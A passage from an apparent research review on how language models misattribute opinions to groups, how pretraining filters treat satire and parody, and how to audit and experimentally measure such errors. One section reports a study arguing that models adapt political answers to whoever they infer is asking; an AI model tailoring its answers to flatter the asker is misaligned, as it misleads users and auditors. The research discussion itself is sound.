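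How accurately a model represents a group's views depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two methods using GPT-4o-mini and 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. In the first method, the model answered 20 times as a member of a group. In the second, it estimated what share of the group would choose each option. The second method came closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases, and its average opinion was closer by about a tenth of the scale. As in Chen and colleagues' study, some of the error comes from making the model pick one answer, since it can repeat the most typical conservative answer 20 times, while 20 real conservatives would give a mix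 of answers.

Models can predict a group's survey answers very closely when they start from good information. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result of a survey question and had them predict the answers of groups defined by traits such as age, sex and education. On questions new to the test, only 3.7% of Opus 5's predicted answers and 3.3% of Opus 5.5's would have had to move to another option to match the real result. The figure was about 6% on opinion surveys, where the models often predicted exactly the national average for a group that differed from it, which understates differences between groups rather than exaggerating them. Imam sells a competing model, so he had no incentive to overstate Claude's accuracy. But the groups were not political parties, and knowing the national result leaves much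 less room for error.

Models also seem better at ordering parties than at judging the distances between them. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested seven models on how much space Japanese and South Korean parties give to issues in their manifestos. When comparing four parties, the models picked the one that stressed an issue most 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. When placing one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22% of the time, below the 38% they would have scored by always giving the same answer. Attia and Chudziak suggest that text about parties often compares them but rarely measures them. If so, a model may correctly place Republicans to the right of Democrats on health insurance but have to guess how far.

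This also explains how a model could do well on one test and badly on another. *JEV versus LLMs* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) describes a study in which Di Leo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly had a model choose the more right-wing of two European parties, then built a scale from the choices. According to Attia and Chudziak, the scale agrees closely with expert ratings. But a scale built this way has no natural units, so the agreement doesn't show that the model would avoid exaggeration on a scale of 1 to 7. Attia and Chudziak also cite a study in which models placed extreme parties too close to the centre.

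Opinions about the other party are harder to predict, especially when they change. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from 526 American voters who met for organised discussions in 2019 and became slightly less hostile to the other party, by 0.21 points on a scale of 0 to 10. After reading the same balanced briefing, GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's became 1.04 points less hostile. Unlike the real voters, the simulated ones in this test had not talked to each other. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models retrieve stereotypes of partisans. That may be true of GPT-5.1, but its voters' hostility fell by 0.75 points when they replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, so its answers are also unstable for some other reason.

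### Where the exaggeration could come from

Parody is one possible source of exaggeration, since parodists exaggerate a party's most recognisable views. But sincere opponents also exaggerate when they write that Republicans want to abolish all public healthcare or that Democrats want to abolish the police, and they probably write far more such claims than parodists do.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an analysis by Ceron and colleagues that found mostly left-leaning political content in English training data. If hostile descriptions from the left were the main cause of distortion, models should distort Republicans more. However, GPT-4 distorted Democrats more, and GPT-4o distorted both parties by similar amounts. These results are weak evidence against that explanation, because the ANES comparison has problems and the GPT-4o test covered only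 one topic.

The exaggeration may also come from party members themselves. People with strong views tend to post more than moderates, and journalists tend to quote politicians who say something striking. A model trained on their words could describe vocal Republicans accurately but typical Republicans badly, even if no one was joking or hostile. Researchers could check for this by comparing a model's placements with the positions of politicians and frequent posters as well as ordinary voters, but none of these studies did.

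Later training may add to the exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B's chat version with its base model. The two gave the same placement in 40% of cases, and in another 25% the base model exaggerated Republicans less. Over the nine seven-point questions, the base model put the parties 1.60 points apart on average and the chat model 2.15. Both figures exceed the real 1.13, which suggests that some of the exaggeration predates chat training. But the base model also placed Republicans to the left of Democrats on urban unrest, and put both parties at 1 on aid to Black Americans. Its smaller average gap partly reflects errors like these, so the difference between the two models is not an exact measure of the effect of later training.

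The studies can begin to separate the effects of later training and question format from the other causes, because researchers varied both while keeping much else the same. They can't separate the effect of parody from that of sincere hostility or the prominence of extreme speakers, because all three reach the model through its training text, which nobody in these studies changed or searched for examples. The size of the error can't distinguish them either, since any of the three could lead a model to place Republicans at 6.9 on health insurance.

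First-person parody is written in the voice of a party member, while hostile description usually refers to members as "them", so parody might have more influence when a model answers as a Republican than when it places the party on a scale. But in the experiment with Sam and Jordan, what models learned from one person's reactions changed their predictions about everyone. If models generalize about political opinions in the same way, parody could affect both kinds of answer about equally.

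## What data filters do with satire

Parody can affect what a model learns about a group only if it gets into the training data, and developers discard most of the text they collect from the web. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on about 3 billion. Developers of many other downloadable models don't publish the exact data mixture, the filtering steps or the list of rejected sources, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Still, the documented pipelines are enough to infer roughly what would happen to a satirical article and a sarcastic comment.

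The satire a data filter encounters can be a full-length mock news story, such as "Council Closes Hospital To Make Room For Bike Lane", or a driver's sarcastic forum reply: "Wonderful, another bike lane. My commute was getting far too short. /s"

### Rules about punctuation, length and addresses

C4 is an older dataset that Google researchers made from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes its filtering rules. Software deletes every line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a full stop or similar mark. It then discards pages that have fewer than five sentences or contain any word from a list of obscenities.

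The hospital story passes these tests unless it contains a swear word. Satirists often swear, and the filter removes any page with even one listed word. The word list alone cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million.

The driver's reply fares worse, for a silly reason. "/s" is not a punctuation mark, so C4 deletes the line, joke included. If the driver types the tag on a line of its own, C4 deletes the tag and keeps the joke. It also deletes a reply that says only "lol". C4 therefore tends to keep the sarcasm that nobody marked. (This follows from the published rules. Dodge and colleagues did not study sarcasm.)

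The developers of FineWeb, a later dataset of 15 trillion tokens, found that the rule about line endings removed about 30% of their text. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), they replaced it with milder rules that remove a whole page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The driver's "/s" would usually survive these rules, but a thread of quick one-liners would not.

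Pipelines also block some web addresses outright. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains aimed at pornography, gambling and fraud, and notes that common blocklists wrongly include blogging platforms and pop culture sites. A satirical site could be listed by a similar mistake. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports blocking all of 5ch.net, a large anonymous forum, which removes its users' sincere posts along with their jokes.

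Deduplication, the removal of repeated pages, can separate satire from its source. When Olmo 3's software finds near-identical pages, it keeps the one that Common Crawl saved most recently, while FineWeb's keeps one at random. Either method could easily keep the geology company's copy of The Onion's article about eating rocks and remove the original, whose appearance on The Onion's site is the best clue that it's a joke.

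### Scores for quality

A quality filter can be much stricter than these rules. The FineWeb team built FineWeb-Edu by having Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on what schoolchildren learn. The team then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings and kept the pages it scored at least 3. This filter removes about 92% of FineWeb, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), whose developers used the filtered data. A threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

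The hospital story and the driver's thread would probably both fail, since neither teaches much. Satire that imitates a lesson has a better chance of passing, and an article in which geologists recommend eating rocks might do quite well. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), which examines such filters by automatically reformatting web pages, discusses the risk that they respond to style instead of content. A filter that does so could pass deadpan satire, which depends on copying a serious style.

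Another well-known filter comes from DCLM, a project for comparing training datasets. It scores a page by how closely its words and word pairs resemble those in a reference collection, which is mostly conversations with GPT-4, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared the two filters in *Organize the Web* and found that DCLM's kept far more entertainment, comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu's. Both jokes would therefore be more likely to pass DCLM's filter, although nobody has checked whether it scores jokes higher than sincere posts.

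Olmo 3 uses a similar classifier but compares each page only with others on the same topic. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the worst 40% of pages on a topic are removed and the best 5% appear seven times. The classifier would probably compare the hospital story with other pages about politics. If the story's prose is clean and well organised, it could rank above a sincere but rambling post by a cyclist, and the model might then be trained on it several times.

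A filter that doesn't check for satire can still change the share of satire in a model's training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts in cyclists' voices are parody, and a quality filter keeps 60% of the parodies but only 30% of the sincere texts because the parodists write better. Parody's share rises from 10% to 18%. With the rates from the earlier cyclist calculation, a literal reader's estimate of how often cyclists scorn red lights rises from 13.5% to about 20%, against a true rate of 5%. If the filter kept a larger share of the sincere texts than of the parodies, the error would shrink. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown for any group.

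### A missing label

Wettig and colleagues also built a system that sorts pretraining text by assigning each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They used a large Llama model to label sample pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. None of the 48 labels is for satire, parody or irony. Humour comes under "Entertainment", together with films and celebrities, and Reddit threads come under "Comment Section".

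The hospital story does not fit naturally into any of the formats. "News Article" is for journalists' work from news organisations, and "Creative Writing" is for stories, poems and lyrics. The Llama model was given each page's web address, so it might well have identified a page as coming from The Onion, but it had no label to record this. Wettig and colleagues deliberately merged rare categories to keep the list short. Olmo 3 sorts pages using only the topics, so it does not use even the distinction between news and fiction.

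None of these papers seems to report how many pages in its corpus come from The Onion or any other satirical site. Anyone could easily find out for C4 by downloading it and searching by web address. Vetter and colleagues searched documents from Olmo 3's training corpus and found plenty of irony and mockery, which is indirect evidence that satirical pages get through the filters.

### How well software can find satire

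Developers concerned about parody can keep all the text, remove suspected satire, add information about its source, or add text that explains the joke. Keeping everything requires no detection, but the model must then learn to distinguish jokes from sincere statements. Removal depends entirely on detection, which is easier for satirical news than for the parody comments in FanChuan.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained one small language model on real news and another on articles from The Onion and The Spoof. They then measured how badly each model predicted the words of a new article. A model trained on real news should predict the words of a satirical story less accurately than those of a real report. The researchers calculated the mean, median, variance and range of each model's errors across an article's sentences, and gave these figures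 and the number of sentences to a simple classifier.

The classifier reached an F1 score of 90.2% on a mix of real news and articles from three satirical sites that were not in the training data. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if precision and recall are averages over satire and real news. If so, the figures imply that the classifier caught about 76% of the satirical articles and wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the real ones.

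The classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.9% on a test set that was almost a tenth satire. Suppose satire made up only one in every 1,000 news articles. At the same rates, in a million articles, the classifier would catch about 760 of the 1,000 satires and wrongly flag about 9,100 real reports, or 12 for every satire it caught.

Some of the classifier's performance also has little to do with humour. Adding sentence count as a feature raised its F1 score from 87.5% to 90.2%, so it was partly relying on article length. According to the two language models, one Onion-style sentence, about a man who gets his information about Der Spiegel from a celebrity news programme, was closer to real news than to satire. Similarly, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, report that classifiers trained on an earlier dataset learned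 stylistic shortcuts rather than the content of the jokes.

A list of satire websites would probably filter professional satire better than a classifier would. It would catch nearly everything The Onion publishes on its own site and hardly any real news. But it would miss copies on other sites and almost all of the first-person parody that ordinary people post on general forums.

### The cost of removing parody

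In the earlier example of 1,000 texts in cyclists' voices, 45 of the 900 sincere texts say that cyclists should ignore red lights, so the true rate is 5%. If a filter removes all 100 parodies, but also removes an average of half of those 45 sincere texts because they sound like parody, 22.5 extreme texts remain out of 877.5. The estimate then falls to about 2.6%.

More generally, if *s* is the true rate and the filter wrongly removes a share *f* of the sincere extreme texts, the estimate after perfect removal of parody is

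(1 − f)s / (1 − fs).

The table compares this with other outcomes. Its last row assumes that parodies which escape the filter are as extreme as the rest.

| Filter | Extreme texts left | All texts left | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 1,000 | 13.5% |
| Removes every parody and nothing else | 45 | 900 | 5.0% |
| Removes every parody and half the sincere extreme texts | 22.5 | 877.5 | 2.6% |
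| Removes 80% of parodies and half the sincere extreme texts | 40.5 | 897.5 | 4.5% |

A filter that removes all the parody, along with this much sincere text, still leaves the estimate closer to the truth than no filter does. The estimate is 2.4 points too low instead of 8.5 points too high. But the model would learn that cyclists hold this view about half as often as they really do. That could matter a lot for a group whose real views include some alarming ones.

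The filter that misses a fifth of the parodies gets even closer, but only by luck. It leaves 18 parodies among the 40.5 extreme texts, which offset most of the loss of the sincere ones it removed. A developer who compared only the final percentage with a survey would conclude that the filter worked, although 44% of the remaining extreme texts are parodies.

A filter would plausibly remove many sincere extreme posts. In FanChuan, several models labeled a furious but sincere comment as parody, largely because it was so extreme. A filter may also remove more text from some groups than from others. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of banned words disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. A sarcasm filter trained mostly on standard English could make similar mistakes with dialects in which the same words carry a different tone.

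### Learning irony from examples

Removing parody from training data could also make a model worse at recognising it. A model presumably learns what parody looks like from many examples and from the replies of people who get the joke. A model trained without any parody would still encounter it in users' messages and search results, and might take it literally. Models took satire literally in both the rocks case and the Radio France case about the alleged salute, and in both the satire seems to have come from a search.

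No published experiment seems to have removed ironic text from pretraining and then tested whether the model could still recognise irony. The closest evidence comes from the FineWeb team, which found that models trained on the filtered dataset FineWeb-Edu were generally worse than models trained on ordinary FineWeb at predicting text from Reddit and 4chan, where irony is common.

Wettig and colleagues measured the same effect on ordinary web text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 12.1 without a quality filter, 14.0 with DCLM's filter and 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's. Yet the filtered models did better on the standard tests, averaging 55.1% with DCLM's filter and 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's, compared with 51.6% without one. Developers choose filters mainly by such tests, so they might not notice if a filter made a model worse at understanding jokes. However, a model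 that predicts Reddit badly may still recognise its sarcasm, and these filters removed far more than irony.

Researchers have paired satirical headlines with versions that people edited to make them serious. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), classifiers trained on such pairs tend to work well on other datasets. This suggests that a developer could remove parody from pretraining and teach irony later from a small set of labelled examples. In the FanChuan results, however, a finetuned model's skill at spotting parody mostly failed to carry over to other subjects.

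### Attaching the source

Labeling documents with their source keeps satire in the training data and restores some of the context that text extraction removed. The main test of this idea is MeCo, a method from Gao and colleagues that puts each document's web domain above its text. They trained the model to predict only the text, not the domain.

After 160 billion tokens, the model that saw domains above its documents for most of its training averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model of the same size. The final tenth of training, in which documents appeared without domains, was essential. A model that saw domains throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them.

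Gao and colleagues also tried other labels:

| Label above each document | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Ending of the address only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| A random code for each domain | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by a model | 56.6 |

Each experiment was run only once, so the small differences mean little. The most interesting result for satire is that random codes worked as well as real site names, even though they show only which documents belong together. A model might therefore learn that The Onion is satirical without a label saying so, from how often documents with its code contradict the rest of the training data.

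A domain label would help much less with the driver's reply, because everyone on a forum shares a domain and his sarcasm would get the same label as a sincere cyclist's post. A full address often names the section of the forum, which helps if the section is for parody but not if one person is joking in an ordinary discussion. Usernames would distinguish the driver from the cyclist, but including them would somewhat reduce privacy. Deduplication might also leave a copied Onion article with the geology company's address, which would make the false claim look more credible.

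MeCo's ten tests mostly cover knowledge and common sense, and a separate experiment measured toxic language. None of them tested whether a model attributes views to the right people. The toxicity experiment shows that the model connected sources with ways of writing, because putting "en.wikipedia.org" in front of its output made the text less toxic. The source also affected accuracy. On one set of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after 4chan's. Perhaps the model would also keep opinions from a parody site attached to that site, but testing this would require asking it about cyclists.

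Explicit warnings failed in Slocum and colleagues' finetuning experiments, which is a reason to doubt that MeCo's labels would help with satire. But MeCo's labels appear on nearly every document from the start of pretraining and help the model predict all sorts of text, so the model is more likely to learn to use them. They may still work poorly for short jokes. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found a weakness with short prompts that disappeared with longer ones, and a sarcastic comment is usually a very short prompt.

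Source labels still look like the best of the four choices for satirical websites. Developers already have the sites' addresses, adding the labels takes almost no effort, and labeling removes no sincere text. None of the four looks good for parody on general forums.

### Explaining the joke

A developer could instead have a model write an explanation for each parody, such as "The writer is a motorist making fun of cyclists." If the explanation comes after the parody, it can't affect how training treats the parody's words, for the same reason a "/s" can't. If it comes first, it resembles the warnings that mostly failed. The explanation might help mainly by adding a correct statement about who holds the view, but it would still leave out what cyclists actually think.

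The current evidence on how well models explain satire comes from satirical news. Gupta and colleagues gave models articles from The Onion and The Betoota Advocate, an Australian counterpart, and asked them to identify each article's target and explain how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5. On 100 Betoota articles, two versions of GPT-5.6 averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying the target and at least 4.9 for the explanation.

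Four small open models averaged about 1.7 to 2.3 for identifying the satire's target, and roughly half of their answers got the lowest score. They often repeated the article's invented people and events as if they were real. A prompt that split the task into steps improved their explanations much more than their identification of the target. The near-perfect scores for GPT-5.6 may be too high, because the judge had no reference answers and three human raters agreed poorly about the quality of explanations. The models were also told in advance that every article was satire, whereas a real pipeline would first have to detect it.

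Adding explanations to training text is practical on a small scale. For *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), researchers continued a model's pretraining on 4,123 documents, which included general web text and commentary by cartoon editors and caption writers. They wanted to improve the model's understanding of cartoons, but a similar design could test whether explanations of parody help a model attribute opinions correctly.

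Doing this across the web would be far more expensive, and developers would be tempted to use a cheap model, as they already do for other kinds of rewriting. For a later stage of Olmo 3's training, Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion tokens. GPT-4o mini recognized only about a quarter of the sarcastic posts in ContentBench. If it took a sarcastic comment literally, the comment's literal claim would enter the training data as the correct answer to a question, without the tone that might have shown that it was sarcastic.

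## How to measure misattribution caused by parody

To tell whether filtering or labeling satire helps, developers need to measure how accurately a model attributes opinions to groups and authors. An audit could measure this in existing models by comparing their answers with people's real views. Researchers would need a training experiment to find out whether parody caused any errors found.

### Auditing answers about groups

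The best benchmark for a group's views is a survey of its members. Suppose a survey asked cyclists whether they may ignore red lights. The auditor switches off the model's web search and asks what percentage of cyclists would say yes. The auditor then tells the model to answer the question as a cyclist, and repeats this a few hundred times in fresh conversations. The two methods can give different results. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was more accurate when it estimated Americans' policy views than when it answered as an American.

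If mᵢ is the share of the model's answers that choose option i, and sᵢ is the share in the survey, the distance between them is

D = ½ Σᵢ |mᵢ − sᵢ|,

which is the share of the model's answers that would have to move to another option to match the survey. Say 5% of cyclists agree, 15% are unsure and 80% disagree, while the model's answers split 13.5%, 16.5% and 70%. Then D is 10%. This number has no direction, so the auditor should also report the signed error on the claim that parodists mock, which here is +8.5 points. (For two groups that answered the same question, the exaggeration formula used for Democrats and Republicans does a similar job.)

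The audit should include questions on some topics that parodists joke about and some that they ignore. If a model exaggerates cyclists' views on red lights no more than their views on bicycle locks, parody is an unlikely explanation. If it exaggerates their views on red lights more, that is weaker evidence in favor of parody, since people who are sincerely angry with cyclists also write about red lights.

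Checking one question at a time can miss errors in how opinions relate to each other. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. The personas' opinions were much more tightly linked than real people's. A model could correctly estimate how many cyclists dislike helmets and how many ignore red lights, but overestimate how many do both. One way to detect such errors is to pair each respondent with a simulated counterpart. For *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), researchers had a model impersonate each of 535 physicists and philosophers of science who had rated their agreement with philosophical statements.

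For questions about a political party's views, the party's official positions make a better answer key than its voters' opinions, because both the questions and the positions are about the party itself. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) uses 4,788 positions that 64 German parties gave to the Wahl-O-Mat, an official website that helps voters compare parties. The parties agreed with 47.5% of the propositions, so a model that always answered "agree" would score 47.5%. *Polistemics* (2026) reviews earlier tests of this kind, in which models deviated from official positions 25% to 54% of the time when they could consult documents or ran in finished products.

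### Auditing answers about authors

Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) is a good first test. Its narrator, an earnest reformer, recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. He also dismisses milder remedies such as buying Irish-made goods, which Swift had seriously urged in a 1720 pamphlet. But Swift shared the narrator's complaint that Ireland's poor live in misery. An auditor can ask a model whether Swift held each of these three views. A model that attributes all of them to Swift would get the first two wrong, and one that attributes the opposite of each to him would get the third wrong.

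Swift's *A Modest Proposal* is a poor test case because it is so famous. Writers have been explaining it for centuries, and this March Religion News Service (2026) described Swift as a clergyman who hoped to "laugh us into correction". GPT-5-mini correctly called the essay satire when it wrote an encyclopedia entry from memory (LLMpedia, *A Modest Proposal*), and GPT-4 has played Swift in an interview (Conversations with Tyler, *Jonathan GPT Swift on Jonathan Swift*). A model can do both by recalling the commentary, without any ability to interpret satire.

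The audit also needs obscure satire, such as columns in student magazines and local newspapers, by writers willing to state their real views. The iSarcasm labels also came from the writers themselves. Gupta and colleagues' prompt for explaining satire is useful for scoring the answers because it separates what the narrator says from what the implied author believes, and asks how the two differ. Scoring on this basis would penalize a model that spots the joke but misidentifies the author's belief.

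Published author-attribution tests mostly work in the opposite direction, from a text to its author, but they show how much an author's fame affects accuracy. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the author of a text and separately rated their familiarity with each writer's name. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the authors of 43.6% of the Reddit texts by people it rated as known, and 4.2% of the rest. For short stories, the figures were 56.3% and 0.7%. When public reviews were grouped by Gemini 4 Argon's familiarity ratings instead, Opus 5.5 was right about 35.1% and 4.5%, so the gap doesn't arise only because a model is rating itself. An audit of satire could use the same ratings to decide which authors count as obscure for a particular model.

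Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, controlled for fame more carefully. To test whether models credit some demographic groups less often, they matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names. They tested 11 models on thousands of quotations. When asked directly for the author, leading models such as GPT-5.1 were right only about 25% to 27% of the time on one of the two datasets.

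Two features of their design would be useful in an audit of parody. They scored wrong names separately from missing names, because inventing an author is a different failure from not giving one. They also used an indirect prompt that asked for the context of the quotation without mentioning the author. Similarly, an auditor could ask a model to describe a satirical columnist's work and check whether it presents the mock opinions as the columnist's own. A direct question about the columnist's beliefs might hint that the columnist is joking.

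### Ideological Turing tests

Researchers can use an ideological Turing test to check whether a model's free-text imitation of a group would convince its members, which survey questions can't show. In this test, a judge tries to tell a sincere advocate from an imitator. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman suggested that liberals can imitate conservatives but conservatives can't imitate liberals. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes Caplan's procedure. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, and liberal readers would question them all for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal.

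Another Econlib post describes a forerunner from 1972, in which students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Supporters rejected more of the pro-war statements written by opponents than of those written by fellow supporters, and opponents did the same with anti-war statements. Each side therefore somewhat misunderstood the other's views.

A larger study found no such difference. For Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, about half of them pretending. Another 746 people judged which statements were real. The researchers measured the judges' skill with

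d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of real statements that judges call real, F is the share of fakes they call real, and z converts a share to its position on a normal curve. Judges who call everything real 60% of the time score zero, the same as judges who flip a coin. Both parties' judges scored about zero, even on statements from their own side. Yet one statistical model was right about 70% of the time, so the fakes did differ from the real statements in some way.

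The researchers also gave 48 statements to ChatGPT in May 2024, when it ran on GPT-4, and it labeled even more of the fakes as real than people did. One fake it labeled as real was a mocking statement in the voice of a transgender Democrat from Portland. This is misattribution caused by parody, but it's a single example from an old model, and sarcastic statements were rare in the study because writers earned a bonus for being convincing. A version of the study designed to test parody could mix sincere statements, earnest imitations and first-person parodies, and calculate d′ separately for the imitations and the parodies.

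The model can also be the imitator in this test, with the group's members as judges. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) set a suitable pass mark in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited people on both sides of arguments about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit, asked them what reasons each side might give, and had other participants rate the reasons. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as with reasons given by people on their own side. They found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics.

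However, a model could pass with a bland answer. Most cyclists would agree that roads should be safer, so that answer wouldn't show whether the model portrays cyclists as scorning red lights. The judges must also know the group. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers chose a model's imitations of a particular person at least as often as that person's real answers, while acquaintances chose the real answers most often. The study had only five strangers and seven acquaintances, but outsiders are still a poor choice of judge for testing whether a model has learned an outsider's caricature.

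Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test, describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. The post's evaluation mainly measures whether Claude gives equally good help to opposing sides, and does not include that test. A model could defend two caricatures equally well and get a high score.

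### Wording, refusals and judges

Small changes in wording can change what a model says about politics. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), replacing one side's contested terms with the other's reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Törnberg and Schimmel argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) that models partly adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking. Both studies concern the positions models take themselves, but a model might also describe cyclists differently to someone who sounds like an angry motorist. An auditor should ask each question in several neutral wordings, and perhaps also in a cyclist's and a motorist's words to see how much the answer changes.

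Refusals can hide a misattribution error or make one appear where there is none. In Anthropic's evaluation, refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 1,000 requests to answer as a cyclist and makes the extreme claim in 135 of the other 910 answers. The rate is 14.8% of the answers given, but if the model had answered every time, it could have been between 13.5% and 22.5%. That range is wider than the 8.5-point error the audit is meant to detect, so the auditor should report refusals separately. A refusal also differs from an answer of "I don't know". Attia and Chudziak told their models to say so when they weren't confident about a party's platform, and an auditor could do the same.

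Someone, or more likely another model, must also decide whether each free-text answer contains the claim. If this judge catches 90% of the answers that do and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't, true rates of 13.5% and 5% will appear as 13.9% and 6.4%. The difference shrinks from 8.5 points to 7.5. In general,

measured difference = (hit rate − false alarm rate) × true difference,

provided the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models. That may not hold if one model has picked up a jokey tone from parody and the judge finds jokes hard to classify.

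Judges can agree and still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of Anthropic's even-handedness ratings, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar task. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. People should check a random sample of a judge's decisions, including ones where two models agree. They should also do the audit's tasks themselves, to show which items are simply hard. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of models misjudging an author's age, lists the lack of such a human baseline among its limitations.

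### A proposed training experiment

No published experiment seems to isolate how parody affects the opinions a model attributes to a group. A proposed experiment follows.

Real groups are unsuitable for this measurement because a model could learn to attribute the same opinion to them from many other texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that real information is hard to remove from training text. For each fact a small model had learned from Wikipedia, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence that named both items (here, Warsaw and Poland). They also deleted sentences that named only one of them, unless the name was very common. A new model trained on the remaining text scored 17.3% on facts Wikipedia had covered, only slightly below the original model's 20.5%. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026)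 avoids this problem by using only fictitious facts, so the documents stating them are the model's sole source.

Experimenters should therefore invent the group too. For example, they could use two fictional islands, Corvane and Hestle. The people of Corvane write sincere posts about ferries, fishing quotas and tourists, and they disagree in realistic proportions. The people of Hestle write parodies in the voice of Corvaners. The parodies exaggerate some of the sincere opinions and add a few claims that appear nowhere else, such as that tourists should pass a knot-tying exam before they land. If the claim that Corvaners want this exam appears in the output of a model trained on all the posts, but not in the output of otherwise identical models trained without the parodies, the parodies must be the source.

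The researchers would build four corpora around the same sincere posts:

| Corpus | What the researchers add to the sincere posts |
|---|---|
| Sincere only | Nothing |
| Unmarked parody | Parodies without labels |
| Marked parody | The same parodies, each with a label above it |
| Neutral text | Posts by Corvaners that express no opinions, with the same total length as the parodies |

The main comparison is between unmarked parody and neutral text. The neutral posts should open with "As a Corvaner" as often as the parodies do, so that the two corpora differ in content but not in how often they mention Corvane. The sincere-only corpus shows whether extra text alone changes the model's answers, and the marked corpus shows whether labeling the parodies reduces misattribution.

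A model might guess some of the parody-only claims without having seen them, since islanders plausibly do care about knots. To rule this out, the researchers should write two sets of such claims and use each in half of the training runs. Both sets should range from plausible to ridiculous, because warnings on false documents made a clear difference only when the claims were absurd. People should write at least some of the parodies, because models might spot another model's parodies more easily than human ones. Other people who don't know the answers should check how many of the parodies are recognisable as jokes.

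The researchers could make parody 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the posts in Corvaners' voices. No sincere post mentions the knot-tying exam, so the literal-reader formula predicts that the model's estimate will rise in direct proportion to the share of parody. A model that discounts the parodies it recognises would give a lower estimate at each share. In separate runs, the researchers should increase the numbers of parodies and sincere posts in the same proportion to test whether the number of parodies matters when their share stays the same. The existing finetuning studies leave this unclear.

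The experiment needs both pretraining and finetuning. Finetuning an open model takes little computing and starts with a model that can already recognise irony, but pretraining addresses the main question more directly and is feasible with small models. Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained theirs on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and their whole project took 1,730 GPU hours. But a model that small may not recognise parody at all. It would then treat parody as sincere, and the results would overstate the danger for large models. Inserting the four corpora into the later pretraining of a larger open model would be a reasonable compromise.

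After training, the researchers ask the model what Corvaners believe and have it answer as a Corvaner, with no parody in the prompt. They also ask about Hestle. If the model attributes the exam to both islands, it has learned something about islanders in general and not about Corvaners. Finally, they show it some of the parodies and ask whether the writers are sincere. This would show whether models that recognise parody also discount it in training. The belief-depth tests used for false claims could show whether the model maintains the attribution when challenged.

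### Estimating the effect

Let t be the true share of Corvaners who hold a view, a the share according to a model trained with parody, and b the share according to a model trained on neutral text. The effect of parody is the error with it minus the error without it:

effect = (a − t) − (b − t) = a − b.

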